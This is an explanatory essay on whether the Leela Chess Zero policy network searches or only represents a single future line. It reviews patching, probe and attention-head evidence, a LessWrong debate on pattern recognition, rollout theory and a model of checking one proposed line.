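# What a single represented principal line implies for claims of learned search

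## How one future line was found inside a chess network

Learned search is the idea that a neural network can learn to search for good actions within its own computation, without anyone programming a search procedure into it. Researchers usually test this idea on board games and puzzles. A chess network takes in a position and outputs a move, and researchers can inspect the computation in between for signs of future moves. They have found such signs in networks that play chess and in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. The signs usually amount to one line of play, which the network then follows. This raises the question of whether a network has searched if researchers can read only one future line from it.

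A single line is compatible with several different procedures. The network may string together its most likely moves and play the first, without testing whether the line is good. It may produce a line, evaluate the final position and drop the line if the result is bad. Or it may examine several lines one at a time and keep only the best so far, in which case a researcher who inspects it at any moment will find one line even though the network has compared many. The difference also matters to an argument about AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Researchers still dispute how broadly this definition applies.

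*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) showed that a strong chess network represents a later move of a winning line in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from board to move. It also showed that the network's choice of its present move depends on those activations.

### Look-ahead and search

In one puzzle from the paper, White's only winning move is knight to g6, which checks the black king in the corner on h8. White's queen covers g8, so the king has nowhere to go and Black must take the knight with a pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, delivering checkmate. A "move" here is one action by one side, which chess players call a half-move or a ply. The rook's move is therefore the third in the line, although it is only White's second.

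Those three moves are the principal line, which is the sequence of moves for both sides that a player or program rates best from a position. Chess programmers call it the principal variation. It is one path through the search tree, which has the current position at its root, a branch for every legal move, and further branches for every reply and each move after that. With thirty legal moves at each turn, a tree three moves deep would hold 27,000 lines. A chess program therefore visits only part of the tree, scores the positions it reaches and returns the path that came out best.

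Look-ahead means representing specific future moves and using them to choose the present one. Search means generating several candidate moves or lines, scoring them, and choosing by the scores. A player who puts the knight on g6 because she notices the mate on h4 has looked ahead. She has searched only if she also followed another continuation, such as an immediate rook move to h4, and rejected it because it scored worse.

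In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a podcast interview, Jenner told Filan that ideally his team would have found a clear search tree in the network. Realistically, they could look for a weaker and much broader kind of look-ahead, in which the network represents moves it is likely to make a little way into the future and uses them to decide what to play now.

### The network

The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess engine that combines a neural network with an ordinary tree-search program. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the two work together. The network outputs a policy, which assigns a probability to each legal move, and a value, which estimates the outcome from the position. The search program uses the policy to decide which branches to explore and the value to score the positions it reaches, then plays the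 move it visited most often.

Jenner and colleagues studied the network without its search program. The network takes one board position and outputs move probabilities in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass. It still plays well. A bot that used only a Leela policy network, slightly smaller than the one in the study, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs.

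Leela's training gives some reason to expect that it learned to search, but also a reason for caution. Its developers trained this version on games that an earlier network had played with the help of tree search, and the policy's target was the share of visits that the search had given to each move. Training therefore pushed the network to reproduce, in one pass, the result of a search through many positions. A network could do this by learning to search, or by learning which moves searches tend to favour.

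Leela has 15 layers, or successive stages of computation, and about 109 million parameters, which makes it roughly the size of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Some networks, including the Sokoban players, are recurrent, meaning they run the same layers repeatedly. Each repetition is called a tick. Leela has no ticks, so any sequential computation must happen across its 15 layers.

Leela is a transformer, the architecture used for language models. A language model keeps a separate set of activations for each word or word fragment, while Leela keeps one for each of the 64 squares. This made the study possible, because a researcher can examine what the network has stored at a given square, such as h4, in any layer. Attention heads, 24 in each layer and 360 in all, move information between squares. Each head computes a 64 by 64 grid of weights that determine how much every square draws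 from every other. Leela's score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square where the piece starts (the source) and the square where it lands (the target).

This last fact led the team to hypothesize that, since the network stores information about the current move on the squares involved in it, it might store future moves the same way. If so, h4 should already hold some information about the rook's mate before White moves the knight.

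### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers test whether it does with interventions such as ablation, in which they set part of the computation to zero and measure how much the output changes.

Activation patching, a subtler method than ablation, overwrites some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Jenner and colleagues run the network on the real puzzle (the "clean" board) and replace the activations at one square and one layer with those from a slightly altered board. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, the replaced activations held something the output depended on.

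The direction of the paste affects what a result can prove. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these tools for non-experts, illustrates patching in the opposite direction from the chess experiments. A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome"; the experimenter then pastes in activations from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and checks whether the answer moves toward "Paris". Such a shift shows that the pasted activations are sufficient to produce the other answer. The chess experiments test which activations are necessary, by disrupting the right move rather than installing a different plan.

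The logit lens is the simplest of these methods. It feeds the activations of an intermediate layer straight to the output head, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to Leela. The lens shows the first move layer by layer, whereas a probe can look for later moves in the line.

All the effects below are in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. A fall of 1.5 from log odds of zero lowers the probability from 50% to 18%. The scale is useful because a fall from 99% to 95% is a large change in log odds but a small one in percentage points.

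### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Jenner and colleagues say they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and nobody expects it to when there is an obvious recapture. To find positions that are hard to judge at a glance, they started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded principal line of at least three moves, and applied three filters.

- They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves. Every move that the player has to find is therefore hard for a network that relies on simple cues.
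- They discarded it if the full network gave less than 50% to any of the player's moves, so Leela solves everything that remains.
- They discarded it if the weak network gave less than 50% to the opponent's reply, which leaves puzzles where the reply is close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles, or one in forty, passed the filtering. The team removed most of the rest because the weak network could solve them. They set the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles by hand, and report that they did not tune the thresholds on any later results.

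The filters shaped what the experiments could find. They kept only puzzles that Leela solves. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may well represent a mistaken line, but there are many such lines and the experimenters would not know which to look for. The opponent's reply had to be forced for a similar reason. Jenner explained to Filan that if the opponent had two good replies, the right follow-up would depend on which one was played, so there would be no single future move to test for. These choices are sensible for a first study, but they largely exclude the positions where a network would most need to keep two continuations separate.

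The filtering also raised the share of sacrifices. The first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the remaining puzzles, against 47% of the original set, because the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it, as with the knight on g6. The results are stronger on these puzzles than on the others. The team suggests that some of the components it found may specialise in sacrifices.

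### The square where the rook will land

Patching needs a second board for each puzzle, and the choice of board determines what the experiment can detect. If the two boards differ a lot, almost every activation differs too, and patching reveals little about look-ahead in particular. Jenner and colleagues automated the choice. For each puzzle they generated a few hundred variants, each with one small change: a pawn added, a pawn removed, or another piece moved to an empty square. They kept a variant only if it pushed Leela's probability for the original best move below 10% while lowering the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also dropped variants that made the position much better for the player, since in these the original move tends to stop being best only because a better one appears, such as capturing a queen. From the rest they chose the variant that changed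 the weak network's probabilities least.

The result is a pair of boards that look alike to a weak player but have different best moves. In the running example, they differ at h6, which lies on the h-file between the rook's landing square and the black king.

Then they patched one square and one layer at a time. In the example, the important square changes with depth. In the early layers it is h6, and in the late layers it is g6. Both are expected, since the two inputs differ only at h6 and the network uses g6 to score the knight move. In the middle layers it is h4, which nothing in the architecture forces. White's rook is still on d4 and will not reach h4 for another two moves.

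The same pattern holds on average over the dataset. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the remaining 61 squares (all except the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves) and averaged those maxima. The average was 0.55, enough to take 50% down to about 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the most influential of the other squares in every puzzle, and the effect of the third-move square is still much larger.

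Oddly, patching the target square of the second move, Black's reply, has no comparable effect. The team checked that overlap between the first and second target squares does not explain this, and they offer two guesses. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Or removing the opponent's best answer may not make the player's first move look worse, so the patch would not change the network's choice. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later trained probes on the same network and found that it encodes information about the opponent's moves, even where patching shows no significant direct effect.

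A sceptic can argue that the importance of h4 does not prove look-ahead, because a network that had learned enough patterns would need that square too. Suppose training had taught the network that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when the king is cornered on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file safely. Checking for this pattern means checking whether the rook can land on h4 and whether anything guards that square, so corrupting the activations there would disrupt the check. Jenner conceded to Filan that the interventions need some interpretation before they count as evidence about future moves. He interprets them that way because the effects are very large and very specific, and he can think of no other good explanation for why the target square of the future move should matter more than every other square on the board.

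### From the third move back to the first

If the network stores the rook move on h4, that information has to reach g6, where the network computes the score for the knight move. To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the example, that is from h4 to g6. The team describes the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. The timing fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square becomes the important one after layer 12.

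In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting the one attention weight on this route to zero, with everything else left in place, cut the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In those positions, the network's decision depended substantially on one of its roughly 1.5 million attention weights.

The same figures show that this route is only partial. Removing the weight has a large effect in about a tenth of the puzzles, and in most puzzles the network still finds the move without it. The result reverses in the minority of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. There, removing the other 4,095 weights hurts more than removing this one. The team thinks the head may do a different job in those positions, and that other heads probably also carry information back along the line.

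### Blocking the consequences of the third move

Knowing that a rook can reach h4 is not much use without knowing what it would do there. The study's most elaborate experiment examines this second kind of knowledge, and it comes closest to the evaluation of a line.

Some of Leela's attention heads have weights that follow the movement rules of one kind of piece. In a "knight head", a square can draw on information from squares a knight's move away, and in a "rook head", from squares on the same rank or file. Jenner and colleagues examined random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the fifteen layers. They hypothesized that the network uses these heads, among other things, to compute what a piece would attack after a future move.

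The researchers therefore blocked information from flowing out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. For the rook mate, this stops rook heads from carrying anything out of h4, except along the link between h4 and the rook's starting square, d4. They left that link intact so that the network could still register the move itself and would lose only the consequence that the rook on h4 attacks the king.

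The team ran the test on puzzles whose principal line is longer than three moves, so that some of the line remained to analyse after the third. The rook mate illustrates the intervention but is not in this subset, because it ends on its third move. The intervention reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Two controls, making the same cut in the heads of other piece types and cutting the flow out of a random square, had little effect.

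This intervention affects a larger share of puzzles than any other, and its effect is hard to explain if the network merely keeps a list of likely moves. What the piece does after it arrives on the third move's square affects the first move. The authors caution that piece-movement heads surely serve many simpler purposes, and that some of the heads involved in look-ahead probably do not specialise in any piece.

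### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions show that the third move's target square matters. They do not show that the network has written down which move will happen there. For that Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, and they copied its form from L12H12. Let $h_y$ be the activations on square $y$ at some layer, and $t_1$ the target square of the first move, which one can read from Leela's own output. The probe predicts the target square of the third move, $t_3$, as

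$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are trained matrices that each compress a square's 768 activations to 32 numbers, and $c$ is a constant. The probe scores how well each square on the board matches the square of the first move, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. An attention head sets how much to draw from each square in the same way, so the probe is about as powerful as one head. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece comes from, given the square where it lands.

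Each layer had its own probe, trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the remaining 30%. Accuracy on the target square of the third move mostly rises with depth and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same probe reaches 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing at random among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even an untrained network preserves some information about the board that a probe can use, but the rise from 15% to 92% must come from what Leela learned.

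The 92% accuracy holds for the filtered puzzles, where Leela plays the winning line and the opponent's reply is nearly forced. Without those conditions, the third move could not be predicted that accurately, even in principle. The probe also hasn't been shown to give control over the network's plan. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often ruins Leela's play, but that similar random changes do too. His team has not shown that adding a direction from the probe can make Leela abandon its best move for a particular alternative.

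The results so far concern the policy output. In an appendix to the published version, Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions on the value output, measuring the log odds of the predicted chance of winning. The results were similar, which they attributed to the two outputs sharing the same network body. Patching L12H12 affects the estimated chance of winning about as much as it affects the choice of move. The only new finding was a head in layer 14 that appears very important to the value output.

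### The limits the authors state

The effects are large where they occur, but some puzzles show none, even after all the filtering. Jenner told Filan that the team had looked at a number of these puzzles by hand and could usually explain them away, but that this perhaps should not convince readers. He called the missing effects one of the big reasons for scepticism.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not describe precisely how the network looks ahead. They also note that their positions are unusually complex, so the role of look-ahead in ordinary play remains unclear, and that chess may favour look-ahead more than most domains do.

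The remaining limitation is that Jenner and his coauthors studied look-ahead along only one line of play. They write that "we do not test whether Leela compares multiple different lines of play", which is what they would be willing to call search. (Cruz has since looked for alternative lines in the same network.) In the interview, Jenner gave two accounts that fit everything they measured. The network might register an attractive mate on h4 and pick the first move that prepares it. Or it might consider several first moves, work out a good follow-up for each, and use the follow-ups to evaluate the first moves.

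## The view that the network follows the line without checking it

Leela could represent the rook's mate on h4 without ever evaluating it. On the simplest reading of the chess results, the network puts together a line of likely moves and plays the first one, and no part of its computation can reject the line.

### Taking the likeliest move at each step

A greedy rollout is a line made by taking the most likely move at each step. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy gives to move $a$ in position $s$, and let $s_0$ be the position on the board. The first three moves are

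$$a_1 = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s_0), \qquad a_2 = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s_1), \qquad a_3 = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s_2)$$

where $s_1$ is the position after $a_1$ and $s_2$ the position after $a_2$. The procedure then stops and plays $a_1$. It tries no alternative at any step, and it never scores the position at the end.

In the running example, this produces the knight sacrifice, the pawn's capture and the rook's mate. To get that far in one pass, the network needs some representation of positions that are not yet on the board. It can be crude, and here it would only need to register that Black's pawn has left the h-file. A researcher looking inside would find g6 marked for the knight and for the pawn that takes it, and h4 marked for the rook, but would find no other first move and no estimate of the final position's value.

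Because of the filters Jenner and colleagues applied to their puzzles, the most likely move at each step is also the correct one, so a greedy rollout reproduces the principal line in every puzzle. We should therefore expect a probe to read the third move with high accuracy whether the network does a greedy rollout or a search.

The patching results are harder to reconcile with this view. In the procedure above, the network chooses $a_1$ before it computes $a_3$, so information flows only from g6 to h4. Corrupting h4 could then spoil the rest of the line but not change the first move. In the experiments, corrupting h4 did change the first move, so anyone who holds this view has to accept that the third move has some influence on the first.

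### Two ways for the third move to matter

One possibility is that the continuation influences the choice of first move. Suppose the middle layers represent a rough set of first moves, including knight to g6, and also represent that a rook could then land on h4. An attention head carries this information back to g6 and raises the knight move's score, because in training such sacrifices tended to be right when a rook was ready to follow. This resembles the first account Jenner gave Filan, in which an attractive future mate leads the network to the move that prepares it. This counts as look-ahead, but the rook move only adds to a score. The network does not evaluate the position after the rook move or work out a line for any other first move.

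The other way requires no computed continuation. In the sceptic's reading, h4 is only one condition in a learned pattern. A probe can read "rook to h4" from the activations because the rook goes there whenever the pattern holds, so the future move is a by-product of recognising the pattern.

Both versions predict that damage to h4 will make the network less likely to choose the knight move. They differ in how far the network's skill should extend beyond the positions it trained on.

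### Look-ahead or a remembered pattern

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, argued for a pattern-based explanation under the post in which Jenner and colleagues presented their results. On this account, the network first learns a crude rule for when the knight sacrifice tends to work. With more games, it learns the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Eventually it gets the sacrifice right without going through the moves. The commenter compared this with human play, saying they would make the knight move instantly in a blitz game (one with only a few minutes on the clock) after a glance at the conditions, without calculating.

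The commenter concluded that experiments like Jenner's cannot, even in principle, distinguish recognition from look-ahead. Both need the information about h4, but they differ in how the network arrives at it.

An unfamiliar position could distinguish a pattern recogniser from a network that goes through the moves. Suppose that no piece had blocked a rook's mate on the h-file in any of the training games. A pattern recogniser might have general circuitry for where a bishop on d2 can go, but nothing would connect that circuitry to the sacrifice, and it would give up the knight for nothing. A network that goes through the moves would reach the position after rook to h4 and detect that the bishop can block the mate. The commenter's "look-ahead" thus includes assessing the positions that the line reaches, which a greedy rollout doesn't do and Jenner's use of the word doesn't require.

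Jenner replied that he saw no crisp boundary between memorising patterns and learning a general algorithm. A network that has seen a bishop block a rook's mate on h4 might learn only that case, or it might extend the lesson to a mate on h3, the whole h-file, rook mates anywhere, mates by a bishop, or a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. Each pattern is slightly broader than the last, with a general algorithm at the far end. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. His main evidence against narrow memorisation was the attention-head results, which suggest that many different positions share mechanisms for considering future moves.

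The commenter answered that the argument did not need a crisp boundary, only a part of the continuum that is plainly pattern recognition and would still produce the same observations. To show that the question is meaningful, the commenter proposed a thought experiment in which a model is trained to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, with one tactical motif removed from the mate-prediction data but not from the move data. The model would still play the mating moves, but to predict the mate it would have to follow its own predicted moves to the end and assess the result. The commenter expected it to fail. Jenner expected mate prediction to generalize to a very narrow motif anyway, but was less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. He thought success more likely if the two predictions came from simple output heads on a shared network, as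 in Leela. If he is right about narrow motifs, success on one would not show that the model had followed the line.

The commenter is right that the importance of h4 does not settle the matter. But one attention head, L12H12, links the third move's square to the first move's square in thousands of puzzles, and a store of separate patterns would have no particular reason to send its conditions through the same head. This favours Jenner's side of the exchange, though it does not show that Leela searches. A network could have a general mechanism that carries likely follow-ups back to the first move and still never evaluate its line. So even if Jenner is entirely right, the weakest reading remains possible in the version where the continuation influences the choice of move.

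### Learning what searches find

Leela's training to match a tree search's visit counts explains how it could play like a searcher without searching. Sandmann and colleagues give the policy's training loss as a cross-entropy, which for a position $s$ is

$$L(s) = -\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)} \, \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search took move $a$ from $s$. The loss is smallest when the policy gives each move a probability equal to its share of the search's visits.

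This formula uses only the visit counts at the root. If a search made 800 visits and sent 720 of them through knight to g6, the network's target for that move is 0.9. The target leaves out the tree below the move, including the pawn's capture, the mate, and every line the search tried and abandoned. A network that reaches 0.9 by recognising the cornered king has the same loss as one that works through the variations.

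After the pawn takes the knight, the new position has its own training target, which presumably puts most of the weight on rook to h4. Training thus teaches each move of a combination separately, as the answer to a position on the board. The network learns a likely move for every position along the line. These are the parts of a greedy rollout, but no term in the loss directly rewards the network for chaining them together before the first move.

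There is also some evidence that the network has not learned everything its training search can find. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on puzzles that Leela's final output gets wrong although an intermediate layer had the solution. The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. They think these positions most likely never occurred in training. A network that had learned typical results of search, but not the procedure, would be expected to fail on such positions. The evidence is weak, though, because a network might work out the right line and lose it later in the pass, which is how Sandmann and colleagues interpret these failures.

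Leela may need even less look-ahead in ordinary positions. In the comments under the LessWrong post, Jenner wrote that, anecdotally, the mechanisms his team found are much less prevalent in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal ones. He told Filan his best guess is that Leela always does some look-ahead, but that heuristics have often already determined the move.

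None of this rules out a learned search. In a sharp position, the visit counts depend on what happens several moves later, so a network that could work through those moves would lower its loss. Before the study, Jenner was "pretty convinced" that a network this strong had to do something search-like. But the network was trained to copy search-quality moves, which weakens that inference.

### Why one line cannot rank two moves

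In backgammon, a rollout means playing a position out to the end many times, with one fixed policy moving for both sides, to estimate what the position is worth. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, turned this into a way of choosing moves. For each legal move $a$ in position $x$, their program makes the move, lets a base policy $P$ play on, and averages the results into a value $V_P(x,a)$. It then plays

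$$P'(x) = \arg\max_a V_P(x,a)$$

Backgammon needs many trials per move because of the dice. They note that one trajectory per action is enough in a deterministic task. In a chess position with thirty legal moves, that would be thirty lines. If each line were three moves long, the program would go through 90 positions, whereas the full tree would have 27,000 lines.

The gains were large even with poor base policies. A random player lost 0.330 points per decision on average relative to the best play, and choosing moves by rollouts cut this to 0.131. A simple network that lost to the strong program TD-Gammon by 0.52 points per game played about evenly with it when using rollouts. In both cases the same weak policy made every decision inside the rollouts, so the improvement came from comparing the values of different first moves. For slower and stronger networks, Tesauro and Galperin stopped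 each rollout after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. Leela has the two outputs that such a truncated rollout needs, a policy to extend the line and a value to score its end.

*Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the general result that a policy choosing its action by this comparison does at least as well as the base policy from every state. The standard method computes a separate value, called a Q-factor, for each available action. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the version for deterministic problems to a paper by Bertsekas, Tsitsiklis and Wu.

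A single greedy rollout provides at most one of these values. In a hypothetical case, the policy prefers a quiet queen move to the knight sacrifice.

| First move | Policy probability | Greedy continuation | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen move | 60% | Black defends, White regroups | 0.55 |
| Knight to g6 | 30% | Pawn takes, rook mates on h4 | 1.00 |

The greedy rollout follows the first row and plays the queen move, which the policy would have played without it. Scoring the end of the line does not help, because 0.55 is good or bad only compared with the value of another move. If the knight move led to 0.40, the queen move would be right. The choice improves only when the network also has the 1.00 from the second row. A single rollout also changes nothing when the policy already prefers the knight move, because the line ends in mate and the network plays the move it was going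 to play.

A network could instead compare its one value with a fixed threshold and drop any line that ends below, say, 0.5. The threshold would take the place of the value of the alternatives, but a network that can drop its line is no longer just following it.

The same reasoning limits what the fed-back continuation can do. When a possible rook move to h4 raises the score of knight to g6, the size of the increase was learned from training games in which such a follow-up went with a good sacrifice. The network benefits from this statistical regularity without checking whether this particular sacrifice works.

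### The third move's effect

Such a regularity has to explain a large causal effect. Patching the third move's target square damages the choice of the first move far more than patching any other comparable square. Patching only transfers what differs between two boards. In the example, the boards differ at h6, a square on the file along which the rook gives mate, so even a pattern recogniser would have to register the difference somewhere. But it could do so directly on g6, where the knight move gets its score. Instead, the information collects on the square where the rook will land two moves later, and then moves to g6. The pattern account is compatible with this route but gives no reason to expect it.

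The fed-back continuation explains the route well. It less easily explains the piece-movement experiment, in which blocking information about what a piece would do from its landing square hurt the first move in most of the longer puzzles. A network that stops at the likeliest third move would gain little from that information. Its line might run further, since Cruz reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and the squares a rook attacks from h4 would help to predict the fourth move. A defender of this view would then have to explain why such late moves influence the first move so much if the network never evaluates them.

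## The view that the network checks one proposed line

On this view, Leela verifies a single line: it proposes the line, works out where it leads, and keeps or drops the first move depending on the result. Late moves in the line should therefore influence the first move. The network still follows only one line to its end, so a researcher who probes it will find only one.

### From proposal to verdict

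On the running example, the procedure has four steps.

1. A heuristic proposes a line. The cornered king suggests the knight check on g6, followed by the pawn's capture and the rook's move to h4.
2. The network works out what the line does to the board. Black's pawn has left the h-file, and the rook on h4 now attacks along it to h8.
3. The network judges the final position. The king has no safe square, and Black can neither block the file nor capture the rook, so White has won.
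4. The network raises or lowers the score of the first move according to that judgement, and then plays the move with the highest score.

A simple formula for the fourth step is

$$s'(a_1) = s(a_1) + \beta\,(v - b)$$

Here $s(a_1)$ is the score that the heuristic gave the first move, and $v$ is the value of the position at the end of the line, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The number $b$ is the value the network expects from playing something else, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to the check.

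If we add the black bishop on d2 from the LessWrong discussion, it can block the mate. The heuristic may still favor the sacrifice, and in this invented case it gives the knight move 60% and a quiet queen move 30%. At the end of the line White has lost a knight without giving mate, so $v$ is low, say 0.2. With $b = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$, the knight move's score falls by 1.5. Its probability drops from 60% to 25%, and the queen move's rises from 30% to 56%. The network then plays the queen move, although it hasn't followed any line that begins with that move.

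A network that only feeds the likely rook move back to the first move would raise the knight's score instead and play the sacrifice.

### Evidence that the consequences count

The strongest evidence for verification comes from an experiment by Jenner and colleagues. They stopped Leela's piece-movement heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, which badly hurt the network's choice of first move in most of the longer puzzles. The second and third steps of the procedure depend on that information.

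Work on longer lines also supports this view. Cruz proposes that the attention head L12H12, which links the third move's square to the first move's, also carries information back from the fifth move's square. In lines where the head could draw on either move, the later one often takes precedence. A verifier would need this later information, since its evaluation depends on where the line ends. However, patching the fifth move's square has a large effect in some types of line and almost none in others.

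Every puzzle in these experiments has a winning line that Leela plays, so a check would have approved nearly all of the lines. Hiding a good consequence lowers the first move's score, but verification also requires that a bad consequence lower it, and the experiments leave that untested.

The altered boards that Jenner and colleagues built for patching give some indirect evidence that the network checks a proposed line. For almost every puzzle, they found a small change to the board that sharply cut Leela's probability for the winning move but barely affected a much weaker network. Leela's probability for an attractive move therefore depends on details that simple cues miss. A network that verifies a proposed line would show this sensitivity, but so would a pattern recogniser that had learned enough exceptions.

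A more direct test would add a bad consequence inside the network without changing the board. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in BT4, a newer Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained sparse replacement layers, which approximate each stage of the computation with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any one time. Many of these features have a recognisable chess meaning. In their main example, White can mate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. Black's rook on f7 cannot recapture because Black's knight on g7 blocks it.

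One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. It was correctly active on g7 and inactive on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. The change also switched off a feature at h7 for queen checks supported along a diagonal, and reduced one that marks mating squares for the queen by 31.5%. So a sign that the opponent has an answer can lower a move's score. However, this is a single position, and the mate is only one move deep. The network was checking an immediate move, which is much easier than checking the end of a line.

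The same position shows that such a check can be unreliable. Without any intervention, BT4 preferred a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%, to the immediate mate. When the team removed White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate, the mating move rose to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations. Applying the rules of chess would have confirmed the mate with certainty, but the network's judgement can underrate a winning move. Even a favourable verdict does not always prevail, since Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers override a winning line in some puzzles.

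### Where the proposal comes from

If the network checks a proposed line, that line must come from somewhere. Jenner gave Filan two accounts of its origin, which his team's experiments do not distinguish. In the goal-first account, the network starts with a checkmate and then prepares it. In the move-first account, it starts with a first move and then judges that move by its follow-ups.

In the running example, a goal-first network starts from Black's king on h8. A rook on an open h-file would give mate, and White's rook can reach h4. Black's pawn on h7 blocks the file, so the plan needs a move that draws the pawn away. A check on g6 would do this, because the pawn could capture there, and White's knight can reach g6. The network then confirms that Black has to capture. The king's only escape is g8, which White's queen covers, so the plan works and the knight move gets a high score.

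A move-first network proposes knight to g6 before it has found any mate, because checks are often worth considering. After the pawn captures the knight, the open h-file makes rook to h4 the natural follow-up. The network detects the mate only when it evaluates that position, and it then raises the knight move's score.

The two procedures end with the same line and the same move, and both require information to travel from h4 back to g6. They differ in which square comes first, and the order of the effects in Jenner's patching results cannot show this. In those results h4 becomes important in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones, which fits the goal-first procedure. The same order could appear if Leela had proposed the knight move early from simple cues, because the team chose altered boards on which a weak network rates the winning move about as highly as on the original boards. Leela's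 activations on g6 would then have been much the same in both runs, and swapping them would have had little effect.

Cruz's results offer a slightly better clue. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, responds more to longer lines that do not. A goal-first procedure needs a goal that the network can recognise in advance, such as a cornered king. A line that wins a pawn after several exchanges usually has no such goal. Leela might therefore work backwards from mates and use some other method elsewhere. The finding is also compatible with a move-first procedure, because mate is the clearest result of checking a line and might produce the strongest feedback.

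Move-first requires a source of plausible first moves, which simple preferences could provide. Sandmann and colleagues read off Leela's preferred move after each layer in a mate-in-two that also begins with a knight sacrifice. The early layers favoured greedy captures, and by layer 9 the network favoured forcing checks. The sacrifice, which is itself a check, became the preferred move only at the end. In the puzzles that Leela solved in an intermediate layer and then got wrong, 76.9% of the correct first moves were checks and 77.9% were captures. A proposer that did little more than favour checks and captures would often include the right move, and most of the difficulty would be in verifying the line.

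### What a check is worth

An invented example shows how much a single check can add. Suppose the first proposal is right 70% of the time. The check rejects 80% of wrong proposals, but also 10% of right ones. After a rejection the network plays a fallback, which is right half the time when the first proposal was wrong. When the first proposal was right, the fallback is a different move and therefore wrong. Over 100 positions, this gives:

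| First proposal | Check accepts | Check rejects | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (70) | 63 | 7 | 63 |
| Wrong (30) | 6 | 24 | 12, from the fallback |

The network is now right in 75 positions instead of 70. The check rescues twelve and spoils seven.

Without a fallback, the check rejects the same 31 proposals, but the network has no alternative moves. It still has to move, so it plays the rejected proposals, and accuracy would stay at 70% even with a better check.

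More generally, let $p$ be the accuracy of the first proposal, $d$ the share of wrong proposals that the check rejects, $f$ the share of right ones that it rejects, and $r$ the accuracy of the fallback when the first proposal was wrong. The check improves play when

$$(1-p)\,d\,r > p\,f$$

In the example this is 0.12 against 0.07. With the same check and fallback, the gain disappears once the first proposal is right 80% of the time. At 90%, the check lowers accuracy to 85%. Verification therefore helps in hard positions and can lose games in routine ones, where the heuristic is nearly always right. That would fit Jenner's impression that the look-ahead mechanisms are much less prominent in random positions than in his puzzles.

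Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves, and the example also suggests how this could have limited what they saw. The invented network gets 75 positions right, and in 63 of them the check accepted the first proposal. A researcher who studied only those 75 would mostly find one line that had passed, and would seldom see the check reject anything.

### One check and a fallback

A chess network always has a fallback, because its policy gives a probability to every legal move. Lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of all the others. In the bishop position, this is how the queen move became the most likely move.

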